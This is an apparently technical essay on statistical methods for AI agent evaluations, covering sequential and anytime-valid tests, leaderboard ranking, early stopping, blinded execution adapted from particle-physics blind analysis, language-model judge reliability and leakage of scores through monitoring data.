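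The stake affects how fast evidence accumulates, because a small stake gains little from a good agent and a large one loses too much on each defeat. Since an average of e-values is still an e-value, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) averages the capital of five bettors, who stake between 3% and 50%, instead of choosing a single stake.

The bettor can also use scores between 0 and 1. With five runs per task, she bets on the difference between the two agents' success rates. If A solves a task four times out of five and B solves it twice, the difference is 0.4, and a 40% stake multiplies her capital by 1 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 1.16. An evaluator who might declare either agent the winner needs a second bettor who backs B, and must wait until one of the two has 40 dollars. After 200 tasks, even a bettor with the best possible stake will have 40 dollars only if A leads by about eight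 points. With five O'Brien–Fleming looks, a lead of 5.8 points is enough. So an evaluator who can commit to a few looks should usually do that, and use betting when she can't plan the looks.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use the same idea to build intervals in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They set up a separate bet against every possible value of a model's true score and keep the values against which the capital has stayed below 1/α. The resulting intervals form a confidence sequence, and with probability at least 1 − α *all* of them contain the true score. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only at one sample size fixed in advance. For A and B, the confidence sequence's interval after 200 tasks would run from about −3 to 13 points at best, compared with −0.5 to 10.5 for the ordinary interval.

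Hsu and Shekhar also tried to shorten evaluations by choosing each question adaptively, using older models' records to predict which answers would be most informative. Their method can remain valid under such choices, but the bets must be smaller if some questions have a low chance of selection. In their preliminary work, uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

### Leaderboards that people watch

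These methods suit leaderboards, which people consult while results are still coming in. Ranking many models also involves many comparisons, each with its own chance of error. Khosravi and Huo set up a bettor for every ordered pair of models. Their method starts with every possible ordering, including ties (13 orderings for three models). If an ordering were true, the bettors whose claims it contradicts would probably gain little capital, so the method discards an ordering once the average capital of those bettors reaches 1/α. It reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on.

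They first tested their method on six simulated models of equal ability, with 200 looks over 2,000 items. Standard methods for ranking with confidence, designed for one look at a 5% error rate, produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of simulated evaluations, compared with 1.6% for their method. The standard methods stayed within their 5% error rate when used once at a planned point, so the repeated looks caused the extra errors.

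Khosravi and Huo replayed stored results for 395 language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, in random question orders. They dropped each model as soon as the method certified whether it was in the top three. This settled the status of all 395 models without error, using 6.2% of the full evaluation. Most of the models were far from third place, so they were easy to rule out. Among the twenty highest-scoring models alone, making the same decisions took 31%. In a separate simulation, dropping models one by one used 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all the models had to continue until every decision had been made.

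Benchmarks differ greatly in how much of a ranking a partial evaluation can support. Halfway through MMLU, the method had certified 50% of the true pairwise differences among the top twenty models. Halfway through WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, it had certified 2%, and halfway through ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, 0%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that distinguishing models of similar ability may take almost the whole benchmark. A team comparing two leading agents should not expect a saving close to what Khosravi and Huo found for 395 models of very mixed quality.

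The meaning of a certified lead also depends on what the method treats as random. On a fixed benchmark, Khosravi and Huo treat each model's score on each question as settled and only the order of questions as random, so their method predicts the result of one complete pass. It does not guarantee the same result on a second pass, in which a model might answer differently, or on new questions. They also cover questions drawn at random from a larger pool, in which case a certified lead supports a claim about that pool.

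*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the variation between passes. It compares ten models by repeating the whole benchmark and checking the results after each repetition. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nine of 20 single passes ranked the models differently from the 20-pass average, always because three closely matched models changed places. After two passes, the paper's method certified 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons, using 67% fewer repetitions than the best competing method.

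Gao and colleagues also found that a bettor can make money even when two agents are equal overall. Suppose A is better at algebra and B is better at geometry by the same amount. A bettor who stakes more on the algebra questions will make money, and her growing capital would be false evidence that A is better on the benchmark as a whole. They prevent this by making each stake proportional to the question group's share of the benchmark.

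### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An evaluator who wants to know how large the difference between two models is, rather than which is better, can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough. She needs about 384 tasks to estimate model A's lead over model B to within four points either way, assuming a 95% interval and a standard deviation of 40 points in the per-task difference. A favourable result does not end the campaign sooner, which removes most of the incentive problem.

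The separation is less complete for a single success rate, because the width of its interval depends on the rate. Estimating a rate to within five percentage points takes about 384 independent runs if the rate is near 50%, but only 138 if it is near 90%. A lucky early streak makes the interval look narrower and can end the campaign too soon, as can a string of failures when successes are rare.

UK AISI's optstop, which Pilditch presented in *Knowing When to Stop* in August 2026, stops repeating an item once the item's success rate is known precisely enough, and stops testing a model on a task set once the overall score is known precisely enough. By default it measures precision with a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. In Pilditch's tests it stopped when this interval was narrower than five points. A fallback rule stops testing when the interval has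 almost stopped shrinking, even if it is still wider than the evaluator asked for.

If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, so a five-point target becomes a one-point target. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, this raises the number of straight failures needed to stop from roughly 60 to roughly 300. With optstop, the team that stopped its cyberattack test after 50 failures would have had to continue.

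Pilditch validated optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten repetitions, or 2,000 planned trials. The software ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the score at that point differed from the full-run score by 0.006 on average and at most 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average saving was 73% for pass/fail scores and 95% for continuous scores, because a continuous score carries more information than a pass or a failure.

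Part of these large savings comes from the design. Ten repetitions of an item provide much less information than ten different items, so a plan with ten repetitions leaves a lot to cut. Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner plans. The settings were exam questions and writing tasks, with no long agent runs. Even the weakest model scored about 5%, so the extra caution near zero was never triggered in these settings, and Pilditch tested that feature separately.

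When the width rule ends the campaign, Optstop guarantees the interval's width but not how often the interval contains the truth. In a simulation of the statistical model it uses for pass/fail scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The average difference of 0.006 is consistent with this, because it measures how closely a shortened run agreed with a complete run on the same items, and both could be wrong about the AI model's performance on other items. Optstop is therefore a good way to save money on a descriptive score. A team that wants to announce that A beats B at a known error rate should use a group-sequential or anytime-valid test.

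### Where the assumptions can fail

All these rules assume that early tasks are representative of the rest. Suppose a benchmark lists its tasks from easy to hard, and agent A's true performance is 15 points better than its rival's on the first 80 tasks and 10 points worse on the other 120. The agents are equal overall, but at the second look A's expected lead of 15 points is above the O'Brien–Fleming threshold of 14.4, so an evaluator following the rule will wrongly declare A the winner more than half the time. Running the tasks in random order prevents this. Inspect can shuffle the tasks, but this option is off by default.

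Shuffling the list is not enough if runs take different lengths of time, because quick runs still finish first. An evaluator should therefore take her first look when both agents have completed the first 40 tasks on the shuffled list, and ignore any later tasks that are already done.

Dependence between runs on the same task can invalidate a bet. Suppose agent A always solves one half of the tasks and always fails the other half, while agent B does the reverse. A bettor who stakes 40% of her capital on A in each of five runs per task multiplies her capital by 1.4⁵, or 5.38, on the tasks A solves and by 0.6⁵, or 0.08, on the others, for an average of 2.73. Her expected capital nearly triples with every task although neither agent is better, because the other four runs always repeat the first. Placing a single bet per task, on the average of the five runs, makes the bet fair again.

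In longer tests, the unit may have to be larger than a task. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026), a test of how models read financial charts, applies early stopping to whole episodes for this reason. Gao and colleagues do the same with multi-turn dialogues, whose scores can depend on each other in any way. They also warn that different random seeds do not make runs independent if the runs share a cache or state on the provider's servers. Nobody can check this from the finished table of scores. If the evaluator has no good reason to assume independence, Gao and colleagues advise treating each complete pass through the benchmark as a single observation, which is safe but slow.

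The system must also stay the same. If a provider updates A's model after 120 tasks, the final score mixes results from two models, and an early lead may have come from the old one. Running A and B side by side on each task protects the comparison from faults that affect both, such as a slow network, but not from an update to one of them. Evaluators can pin the model version where the provider allows it, and state in the plan that a version change ends the campaign or starts a new one. The same rules should apply to the harness and grader, because repairing either one halfway through changes what the scores measure.

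### The estimate after a valid early stop

Even with a corrected threshold, the measured lead at stopping overstates the true lead on average. Suppose A's true lead is eight points and the evaluator uses Pocock's rule. About one campaign in eight will stop at the first look, where stopping requires a measured lead of at least 15.3 points, and the average reported lead in those campaigns will be about 18 points. Stricter early thresholds make such stops rarer but increase the exaggeration when they occur. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a campaign can stop after 40 tasks only if the measured lead is at least 28.8 points.

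Ciolino and colleagues note that stopping for futility can instead bias the estimate towards no difference and leaves a wider interval. In the Brazilian stroke trial, the odds ratio barely changed, from 2.24 to 2.28, when 47 more patients joined after the first 174. This is weak evidence that early estimates will hold up in other trials, because it is only one trial.

An evaluator can at least report an interval that matches the stopping rule. For five Pocock looks, this means adding and subtracting 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, so a lead of 18 points after 40 tasks has an interval from about 3 to 33 points. Confidence sequences are valid at the stopping point without adjustment, although their midpoints are still biased. To reduce the bias, the evaluator can report a bias-adjusted estimate, which is the value of the true lead for which the whole procedure would, on average, report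 the observed lead.

If the size of the lead matters, the cleanest way to estimate it is to run a fixed number of additional tasks after stopping and use only those scores. With 80 new tasks, the standard error is 4.5 points, and the estimate is unbiased because the new scores did not affect the decision to stop. The additional tasks offset some of those saved by stopping early.

### When to look and when to hide

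Interim looks are the better choice when hiding the scores is impossible or wasteful. Public leaderboard operators cannot hide the scores they publish, and a screening of 395 models would waste most of its budget if evaluators could not drop weak models early. In a test for a dangerous capability, a single confirmed success may be enough to show that the model can do the task, and the developer should hear of it immediately.

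A stopping rule corrects only for decisions about when to stop. Ville's inequality does not apply when an operator sees A falling behind and raises its token limit, or when a team starts to doubt the grader only after a disappointing interim result. Hiding the scores protects against more than any stopping threshold can when staff can still change prompts, limits, exclusions or code and the result is likely to be close.

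The two approaches also work together. A program can apply the O'Brien–Fleming rule to scores that nobody else sees and tell the staff only whether to continue. If the campaign continues after 120 tasks, the staff learn that neither agent leads by 9.6 points or more, but not which one is ahead. Medical trials often assign this role to an outside board. Ciolino and colleagues recommend that the board treat the thresholds as guidance and weigh them against everything else it knows about the trial. The board can then use its judgment about safety or data quality, and its members have no part in running the trial.

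## Blinded execution, step by step

In blinded execution, nobody who can change an evaluation campaign sees its scores or transcripts until a planned moment called unblinding. In the campaign comparing agents A and B, the evaluator would hide every pass and failure, the running success rates, and the transcripts, which often reveal whether the repair worked. She would hide them from herself, the engineers who can edit the harness, the manager who controls the budget, and any coding agent that supervises the runs. Unblinding comes after the last run has ended, the analysis code is final, and someone has checked that the campaign followed its plan. A person or program with no say over the campaign, such as an outside board, can look earlier.

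### Other practices called "blind"

Evaluators also use the word "blind" for tests with secret questions. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme (NIST, 2026) tests models on "blind data" in a sequestered environment so that developers cannot train on the questions. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an exam whose problems and problem types stay secret until developers have frozen their submissions. Neither design stops the organisers from watching scores arrive. Under Cruz and Aji's proposal, if organisers discover a scoring bug during the evaluation, they disclose it, repair the harness and rerun every submission. This treats the models equally, but the organisers may look harder for a bug when the ranking surprises them.

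In blind grading, the grader does not know which system produced an output. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam with 50 participants, including eight language models. The researchers copied the models' essays into the same answer booklets the human candidates used, and did not tell the three examiners that any candidate was a machine. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven models score answers to 58 questions, once without the name of the model that wrote the answer and once with it. The name made little difference on factual questions. On questions about the politics of computer chips, one judge scored another model's answers seven points higher when the name was shown (p = 0.025). Pardasani and Singh compared dozens of judge-author pairs, so chance alone would produce a few such p-values.

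*KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) uses "blind" in yet another way, to describe testing a proof-checking system on three statistics papers while withholding the published corrections from it.

| Practice | Hidden material | Hidden from | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test questions | Tasks | Developers of the tested systems | Submissions are final, or longer |
| Blind grading | Which system produced an output | Graders | Scoring is complete |
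| Blind analysis | The result | Analysts | The analysis is final |
| Blinded execution | Scores and transcripts | Everyone who can change the campaign | The campaign is over and the analysis is final |

A campaign can combine all four. Only blinded execution addresses optional stopping, reruns of bad results and repairs that depend on who is ahead.

### Why hiding the scores works

Suppose a blinded campaign may end after 120, 160 or 200 tasks, depending on when the money runs out. For each of these numbers, a single test at the end has a false-positive rate of 5%, provided that the scores did not influence the number. The overall rate is a weighted average of 5%, 5% and 5%, so it is also 5%. In symbols, if *N* is the number of tasks completed and *Z* is the lead in standard errors,

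P(false positive) = Σₙ P(*N* = *n*) × P(|*Z*| > 1.96 given *N* = *n*),

and the last factor equals 0.05 for every *n* if *N* is independent of the scores. When the evaluator can see the lead and stop on it, the campaigns that end after 120 tasks are disproportionately those in which luck had produced a large lead by then. The last factor is then well above 0.05 for *n* = 120. With five looks, this is how the overall rate reaches 14%.

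Blinding helps the estimate in the same way. In the earlier example with two halves and a true lead of five points, an evaluator who stopped whenever the first half was good reported six points on average. If half of all blinded campaigns run out of budget at the midpoint, those campaigns report nine points or one point with equal probability, and the average stays at five.

The same argument applies to exclusions, limits and repairs. If the evaluator finds halfway through that the grader rejects valid solutions with an unusual file name, she can fix it without knowing which agent will gain. The repaired plan is one she might have written at the start. Preregistration alone is less flexible, because an unforeseen problem forces the team to choose between following a bad plan and visibly departing from it. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends that psychologists use blinding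 to complement preregistration, because it lets the analyst settle on a plan after the data exist without knowing the outcome.

She also keeps the ordinary significance threshold, so after 200 tasks a lead of 5.5 points is significant, whereas the O'Brien–Fleming rule would require 5.8. But she can't stop early for a large lead.

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists began hiding results from themselves long before AI evaluators did. In work published in 1932, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass. To calculate it, he needed to know the exact angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to build an angle close to 340 degrees, but not exactly 340. According to *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, he measured the angle accurately only when he had finished his analysis and was ready to publish.

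The practice became common much later. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) traces its modern form to a search for a rare particle decay at Brookhaven National Laboratory around 1990. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) instead credits Luis Alvarez with its first use in particle physics. He suggested it to a group that had corrected its raw data, chosen which experimental runs to accept, and then claimed to have discovered free quarks. The group published no further results on free quarks.

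Klein and Roodman looked for signs that physicists' measurements were biased towards expected values. They compared historical measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, with the published average at the time and with the modern value. If the stated uncertainties are right, the squared distance from the true value, in units of the uncertainty, should average about 1. It averaged 1.6 when measured from the earlier published averages and 3.0 when measured from the modern values, so the measurements lay closer to the values accepted then than to those accepted now. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Klein and Roodman selected the measurements themselves, and they point out that a flaw shared by several experiments could produce the same pattern.

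Klein and Roodman also calculate how small biases add up. An analyst starts with 2,500 events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of the remaining events, leaving about 870. If she tunes each rule while watching the result and so keeps 1% too many events each time, the final count is about 10% too high, because 1.01¹⁰ is about 1.105. The excess is about 91 events, or three standard errors, even though there is no real effect. An evaluator who makes ten small decisions about exclusions and grading can accumulate bias in the same way, though Klein and Roodman note that a 1% bias in every rule is hard to achieve in practice.

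Klein and Roodman list four things that physicists hide, depending on the experiment: the events in the region where a signal would appear, the numerical result, the number of events, or a fraction of the data. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes the hidden offset, one way to hide a numerical result. A program adds a fixed secret number to the result, the analysts finish their work on the shifted value, and the program removes it at unblinding. Physicists do not use an offset for significance tests, because significance depends on the result's distance from zero, which the offset conceals.

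Suppose A leads by 5 points and the secret offset is 12, so the analyst sees 17. If she drops ten tasks with unreliable tests and the displayed number rises to 18.5, she does not know whether A is ahead, but she has learned that dropping them helps A by 1.5 points. The offset would stop a physicist from steering towards a familiar value, but not an evaluator who wants A to score higher. The KTeV experiment, which studied the decay of particles called kaons, solved this problem by also multiplying the result by a secret +1 or −1, so the analysts could see that a change moved the result but not in which direction.

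In a *Nature* essay, MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. Christensen, of the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences, quotes their definition: researchers make every analytical decision and debug every program before they see the results. Blinded execution hides the results earlier, while the data are still coming in. Particle physicists mostly hide results from the people analysing the data, but an AI evaluator can also respond to a result by rerunning a task or changing a prompt within minutes.

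Critics of blind analysis say that it is slow and that it can delay unexpected discoveries. Klein and Roodman take the second complaint seriously, and quote a physicist whose team was looking for a decay thought to occur less than once in a million times and concentrated on reducing the background. The decay actually occurred about once in ten thousand times, and the signal "could have been seen on the first day". Similarly, an evaluator could spend two weeks on a blinded campaign before discovering that one agent failed every task because of a broken tool.

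*A precision measurement of the muon decay parameter delta* (2011) argues that hiding a result does not impede the work, because a measurement's value contains no information about whether it is correct. That holds for a physical constant that could plausibly take many values, but less so for an agent's success rate. A score of zero on 200 tasks that similar agents can usually solve is strong evidence of a fault, and a blinded team would not see it. The team has to rely on a pilot and on records other than scores to find faults. In the airline benchmark that Liu re-examined, the grader returned scores for 98% of one agent's runs but only 51% of the other's. A count of graded runs would have exposed that gap without showing any results. Other faults appear only in the transcripts, so the team will find them late unless the pilot reveals them.

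### Leaks, expectations and shared roles

The argument for blinded execution assumes that decisions do not depend on the scores. Locking the score file does not guarantee this, because the duration and cost of runs can reveal how an agent is doing. People also see scores by accident, for example when a harness prints an accuracy figure at the end of each batch or a coding agent mentions it in a progress report. *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023), which describes the MUSE particle experiment's blinding scheme, includes preventing accidental release among the aims of such a scheme. If someone sees a score, the team should record who saw what and when, and exclude that person from later decisions.

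Expectations are harder to remove. Most evaluators of well-known models have already seen their results on other benchmarks. Suppose everyone expects A to beat B. The false-positive rate stays at 5% even if this expectation influences when they stop, because a belief formed before the campaign contains no information about the luck of these particular runs. But expectations can bias any decision that affects the two agents differently, even when the scores are hidden. If crashed runs would otherwise count as failures, excluding them can only raise an agent's success rate. If A has crashed 30 times and B five times, the evaluator knows from the crash counts alone that excluding crashes will probably help A more. She should write the exclusion rule before the campaign and apply it to both agents. She can also label the agents X and Y so that staff don't see their names, although prices, speed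 or writing style may reveal which is which.

Strong expectations also affect what happens after unblinding. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a common sequence in which a physicist gets a surprising result, looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the result agrees with theory. The mistake is to stop looking then, because other bugs may remain. A team is likely to check the campaign more thoroughly if A unexpectedly loses than if A wins. Completing all checks before unblinding is the best protection.

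Blinding also requires dividing the work between people. Bayesian Spectacles assigns the blinding to a data manager and the design of the analysis to someone else. In a small AI team, one engineer may have written the grader, run the harness and promised the result to a customer. If she also holds the key to the scores, only her self-control keeps her from looking at them. A program can do the blinding if a colleague outside the project holds the key. A person working alone can still postpone grading, but nothing prevents her from reading the outputs.

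Pardasani and Singh observe that an operator can claim to have run a blind evaluation and nobody can verify it. They propose that each judge publish a hash of its score before learning which model it has graded. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. The judge combines the score with a secret random number before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could find the score by hashing every possible score and looking for a match. After learning the model's identity, the judge reveals the score and the random number, and anyone can check them against the hash. This shows that the judge did not change its score afterwards, but readers still have to trust that the operators had not seen the score.

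### The procedure

For agents A and B, blinded execution would go as follows.

1. The team runs a pilot on tasks that are not among the 200 and looks at everything, including scores and transcripts. None of these tasks may count towards the result. Physicists who claim a fully blind analysis likewise leave out the early data they used to design it.

2. The team freezes the plan and the code. The frozen material includes the tasks, their random order, prompts, limits, model versions, the grader, the exclusion rules and the analysis program. A sealed manifest lists all these files with their hashes, so that a reader can later check that nobody replaced one.

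3. The operators start the campaign and see only operational data, such as the number of completed runs and error codes, from a list chosen to reveal little about the scores. They switch off every display of accuracy, including the interim metrics that Inspect can compute.

4. The outputs remain ungraded if possible, because a score that does not exist cannot leak. Inspect can run an evaluation without scoring it and score the logs later. Some graders have to work immediately, for instance when they test software on a virtual machine that the harness then deletes. In that case the grader encrypts each score as it writes it, with a key that no operator has. The harness encrypts the transcripts too.

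5. Someone checks that the campaign followed the plan, using criteria from the frozen plan and no scores. All 2,000 runs should have a recorded outcome, the hashes should match, the model versions should be constant, and both agents should have had the same limits.

6. The analyst tests her program on scrambled data. For each of the 200 tasks, a program tosses a coin and, on heads, swaps the labels A and B. The lead in the scrambled data is pure noise, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the analysis finds a significant lead in many more than 5% of 1,000 such scrambles, it has a bug. The exercise reveals almost nothing about the true result, because with a five-point lead the spread per task appears as 40.3 points instead of 40.

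7. The team unblinds once, by running the frozen analysis on the real labels and saving its output.

Han and Kim (2026) used both the pilot and the frozen manifest in *Agreement Without Alignment*, a study of panels of language models that grade texts against a written rubric. Before the evaluation, each of the five judges scored 30 synthetic items. Failures at this stage led them to discover that one provider's batch service ignored their required output format. In a controlled test, none of 20 outputs conformed under the original setting, but all 20 conformed under another documented setting. Simple outputs containing only a score had passed under both. A separate cost pilot showed that a length limit had cut off nine of 90 outputs from another judge. Han and Kim fixed both faults, then sealed a manifest of the six rubric versions, the judge settings, the sample of texts and the order of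 submission.

In physics, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* requires a collaboration to accept the result after unblinding without changing any step, or else the analysis is not fully blind. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* allows an exception when people would think you stupid not to make a change, for example if every dark matter candidate had appeared at midnight on the same weekend of each month. An evaluator who finds such a fault should publish the planned and corrected results together, and label the correction as made after unblinding. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of language-model judges, lists every run in its appendix and similarly labels each one as committed to in advance or added afterwards as exploration.

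This procedure does not suit evaluations in which staff must read each transcript to decide whether the run counts, because the transcript usually shows whether the agent succeeded. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind technique can work in a similar case, when people accept or reject events by inspecting them one at a time.

### Validity before support

The check in step 5 has to come before unblinding. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026), a study of whether two language models write more similar programs from structured instructions than from ordinary prose, gives two reasons. A corrupted run can produce numbers that look like a genuine finding of no effect, and once researchers can see the numbers, they can decide whether a fault invalidates the run based on which decision they prefer.

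Panossian's plan allowed three verdicts. If an integrity check failed, the run was invalid and supported no scientific conclusion. If a valid run missed any of 27 criteria, the hypothesis was not supported. The hypothesis was supported only if the run met all 27 under two methods of calculation. The plan also fixed the sentences Panossian could write for each verdict.

Neither stage of the study, each with 320 samples, supported the hypothesis. The second stage also failed one of its 13 validity checks, which required every step to run only once. Three steps had timed out while a program was verifying stored timestamp files, and the harness repeated them. The software recorded the stage as INVALID, and under the plan, failing this check invalidates a run. Panossian still reports a valid null result, arguing that the timeouts happened before the program had read any sample and that all 320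 samples were complete.

That explanation is convincing, but it was still a judgement about whether a fault was fatal, and it appears in a paper that already contains the results. The judgement had little effect on the outcome, since the second stage met only six of the 27 criteria under either method. The problem arose because the check's wording treated a repeated file verification like a repeated request to a model. A team can avoid such a conflict by reviewing each validity check during the pilot and asking whether failing it should discard the campaign.

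### Which campaigns hid their scores

Clear examples of blinded execution in AI evaluation are hard to find. In several 2026 campaigns, teams froze a plan, hid some information, or did both.

Han and Kim relied mainly on freezing their plan. They sealed the manifest before extracting the human ratings for the evaluation texts, so they could not have adjusted the rubrics to match those ratings. They do not claim that anyone hid the judges' scores during the run, and one of their two main outcomes, agreement among the judges, could be calculated from those scores alone. They had little scope for optional stopping because they completed all 129,770 planned requests, which took just under 24 hours. During the run, the program that submitted requests stopped for an unknown reason. Han and Kim restarted it and resubmitted one batch of 100 requests because the provider's records showed that the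 batch had never arrived. They could make that decision without seeing any scores. Agreement among the judges rose on one of three datasets, but agreement with human experts did not detectably change, and their reporting rule required them to report both results.

Panossian hid more by giving the scoring program only opaque identifiers, so it calculated every score without information about which programs came from the structured instructions. The study saved the scores and committed to their hash before using the real labels, and the software would have rejected any score file that contained a real label. Panossian also reports abandoning an earlier version of the study because of an instrument failure, without knowing the outcome. Hiding the labels protects the scoring and the comparison more than a frozen plan does, but it does not by itself keep staff from seeing the outputs while the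 models are running.

Two other teams hid labels from graders. *SGHA* (2026), which compares methods for finding research problems, froze all candidate outputs before five judge models scored them, and used the key linking outputs to methods only after scoring. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) hid from its judge models which system had written each answer, and stored their scores in files that allow additions but no undetected changes. These precautions blind the graders but don't establish whether operators could see the totals.

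*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, comes closer to the flexibility that blinding permits. Its hypotheses and exclusion rules were final before the full collection, except for one amendment after an independent review. The amendment came before anyone had computed a statistic for the main tests and before the English part of the collection began. The paper thus reports which results had been computed when the plan changed, although a person can form an impression from raw scores without computing a statistic.

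*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that used timing instead of secrecy to keep the test models' scores from influencing the plan. The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, preregistered the whole protocol on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released later. They could not have tuned the plan to the scores of these six models, which did not yet exist. But the design did not hide the new models' scores during the runs, so only the preregistered exclusion and analysis rules limited what the researchers could do.

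### Flawless execution with an unreliable judge

Klein and Roodman write that blind analysis solves "one and only one problem", the influence of the experimenter's expectations. It does not correct errors in the measuring instrument. A language model that grades outputs is such an instrument, and *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) shows how badly one can perform in a carefully run campaign.

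The study was designed to test whether a model can tell from part of a worked arithmetic solution whether the final answer will be right. The plan required the judge model to first pass reliability checks with thresholds fixed in advance. Neither of the two campaigns got past these checks. The audit covers 52,988 request attempts across these campaigns, earlier work and follow-up work. The main results rest on far fewer measurements, including 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests, so this total is not their sample size.

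In one run the judge assessed four solutions to each of 80 problems, and the harness repeated a tenth of the measurements. All 3,312 requests received a response, with no retries or transport errors. Zhu and Zhang then compared the judge's first and second rankings of the four solutions using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.400, below the plan's required minimum of 0.90.

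On repetition, the judge's individual scores typically changed by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the scores of the two closest solutions to a problem typically differed by only 0.0000000003, so tiny changes were enough to reverse their order. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so there was nothing meaningful to rank. More repetitions would not have helped much. In a simulation with 748,000 requests, the judge failed the check in all 500 attempts.

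The second campaign sent the same 100 requests to the judge model twice, a day apart, each asking for a ranking of ten items. The files matched byte for byte and the provider's metadata had not changed, but the judge returned the same ranking only 78 times, when the plan required 99. In later tests, agreement was about the same within a single day (0.805) as between days (0.800), so the time gap was not the cause. Zhu and Zhang suspect the cause is that providers process many customers' requests together, which can slightly alter a model's calculations.

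The frozen plan prevented selective reporting here. On the same 100 requests, the judge chose the same top item 95% of the time and put pairs of items in the same order 98.6% of the time. A team free to choose a measure afterwards could have used these figures to call the judge nearly stable. But the frozen plan and the clean execution record did not make the judge reliable, and blinding the scores would not have either. Blinding would have delayed the discovery that the judge was unreliable if the team had left the reliability checks until unblinding.

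Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks were close to a worst case for a language-model judge, so the reliability of 0.400 is not typical. They also blame themselves for fixing the thresholds before measuring how much the judge fluctuated. They estimate that a pilot of about a thousand requests, or 2% of the total, would have shown that neither threshold was reachable. An evaluator who plans to use a model to grade A and B should therefore have it grade the same pilot outputs several times. If the scores vary by more than the lead she hopes to detect, she needs a better grader before she freezes anything.

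## Which monitoring data can be watched

Operators of a blinded campaign still have to notice when a provider goes down, a disk fills up or the harness stops handing out tasks. They need monitoring data that shows these faults without revealing how well the agents are doing.

A quantity is safe to watch if knowing it would not change anyone's estimate of the scores, given what the plan already says. If *S* stands for the scores and *M* for the monitoring data, the criterion is

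P(*S* | *M*) = P(*S*),

where both sides take the plan as known. If staff base every decision on *M* alone and *M* meets the criterion, their decisions are independent of the scores, which is what keeps the false-positive rate of a blinded campaign at 5%. Leakage is the degree to which operational data reveal the hidden scores.

A figure can hint at which of A and B is ahead even if computing it requires no scores. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that end a coding agent's run early, for example once the agent's own tests have passed twice on the same patch (its proposed change to the code). It splits a rule's effect on the success rate into three factors: how often the rule fires, how often the patch would have changed afterwards, and whether those changes repair or break it. Only the last requires the benchmark's hidden tests. But how often the rule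 fires depends on how often an agent sees its own tests pass, so an operator who could see that figure for A and B would have some idea of which was ahead.

The table sorts the usual monitoring data for the campaign comparing A and B.

| Data | Safe to watch? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs queued and finished, both agents together | Normally | The plan fixes the total |
| Server errors, both agents together | Normally | Most come from the provider and affect both agents |
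| Hashes of planned requests | Normally | They depend only on the plan |
| Tokens, steps, time and cost | Doubtful | Failed runs are often longer |
| Timeouts | Doubtful | Most of these runs have failed |
| Refusals | Doubtful | A refusal usually means failure, and in a safety test it may be the result itself |
| Errors by agent | Doubtful | Longer runs meet more server faults |
| Scores and running averages | No | They are the result |
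| Submitted answers | No | A reader can often tell whether they are right |
| Transcripts | No | They usually show whether the run succeeded |

Even for the safe rows, safety depends on how the data is displayed. If 50 runs are always in progress and 25 finish every hour, the average run lasts two hours, so anyone who can see a clock and a count of finished runs can work out the average duration. A combined count for both agents reveals little about which is ahead, but separate counts would show which is slower. Hashes of requests are safe if the plan fixes the requests' text, but a hash of a multiple-choice answer is unsafe because anyone can hash each possible answer and look for a match, as they could with an unprotected hash of a score.

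### What an average token count gives away

Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. Suppose the pilot showed that successful runs use 100,000 tokens on average and failed runs 200,000. If the success rate is *p*, the average over all runs is

100,000 × *p* + 200,000 × (1 − *p*) = 200,000 − 100,000 × *p*.

If the display shows an average of 130,000 tokens, *p* must be 0.7, so the operator can tell without opening a score file that the agent succeeds 70% of the time.

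If token counts vary by about 50,000 within each group, an observer can use the average over 1,000 independent runs to estimate the observed success rate to within about three points. Comparing the averages for A and B gives the lead to within about 4.5 points, so a five-point lead would be just large enough to detect. These estimates assume that the pilot's token averages hold in the main campaign. If failed runs there average 180,000 tokens instead of 200,000, an overall average of 130,000 corresponds to a success rate of 62.5% rather than 70%.

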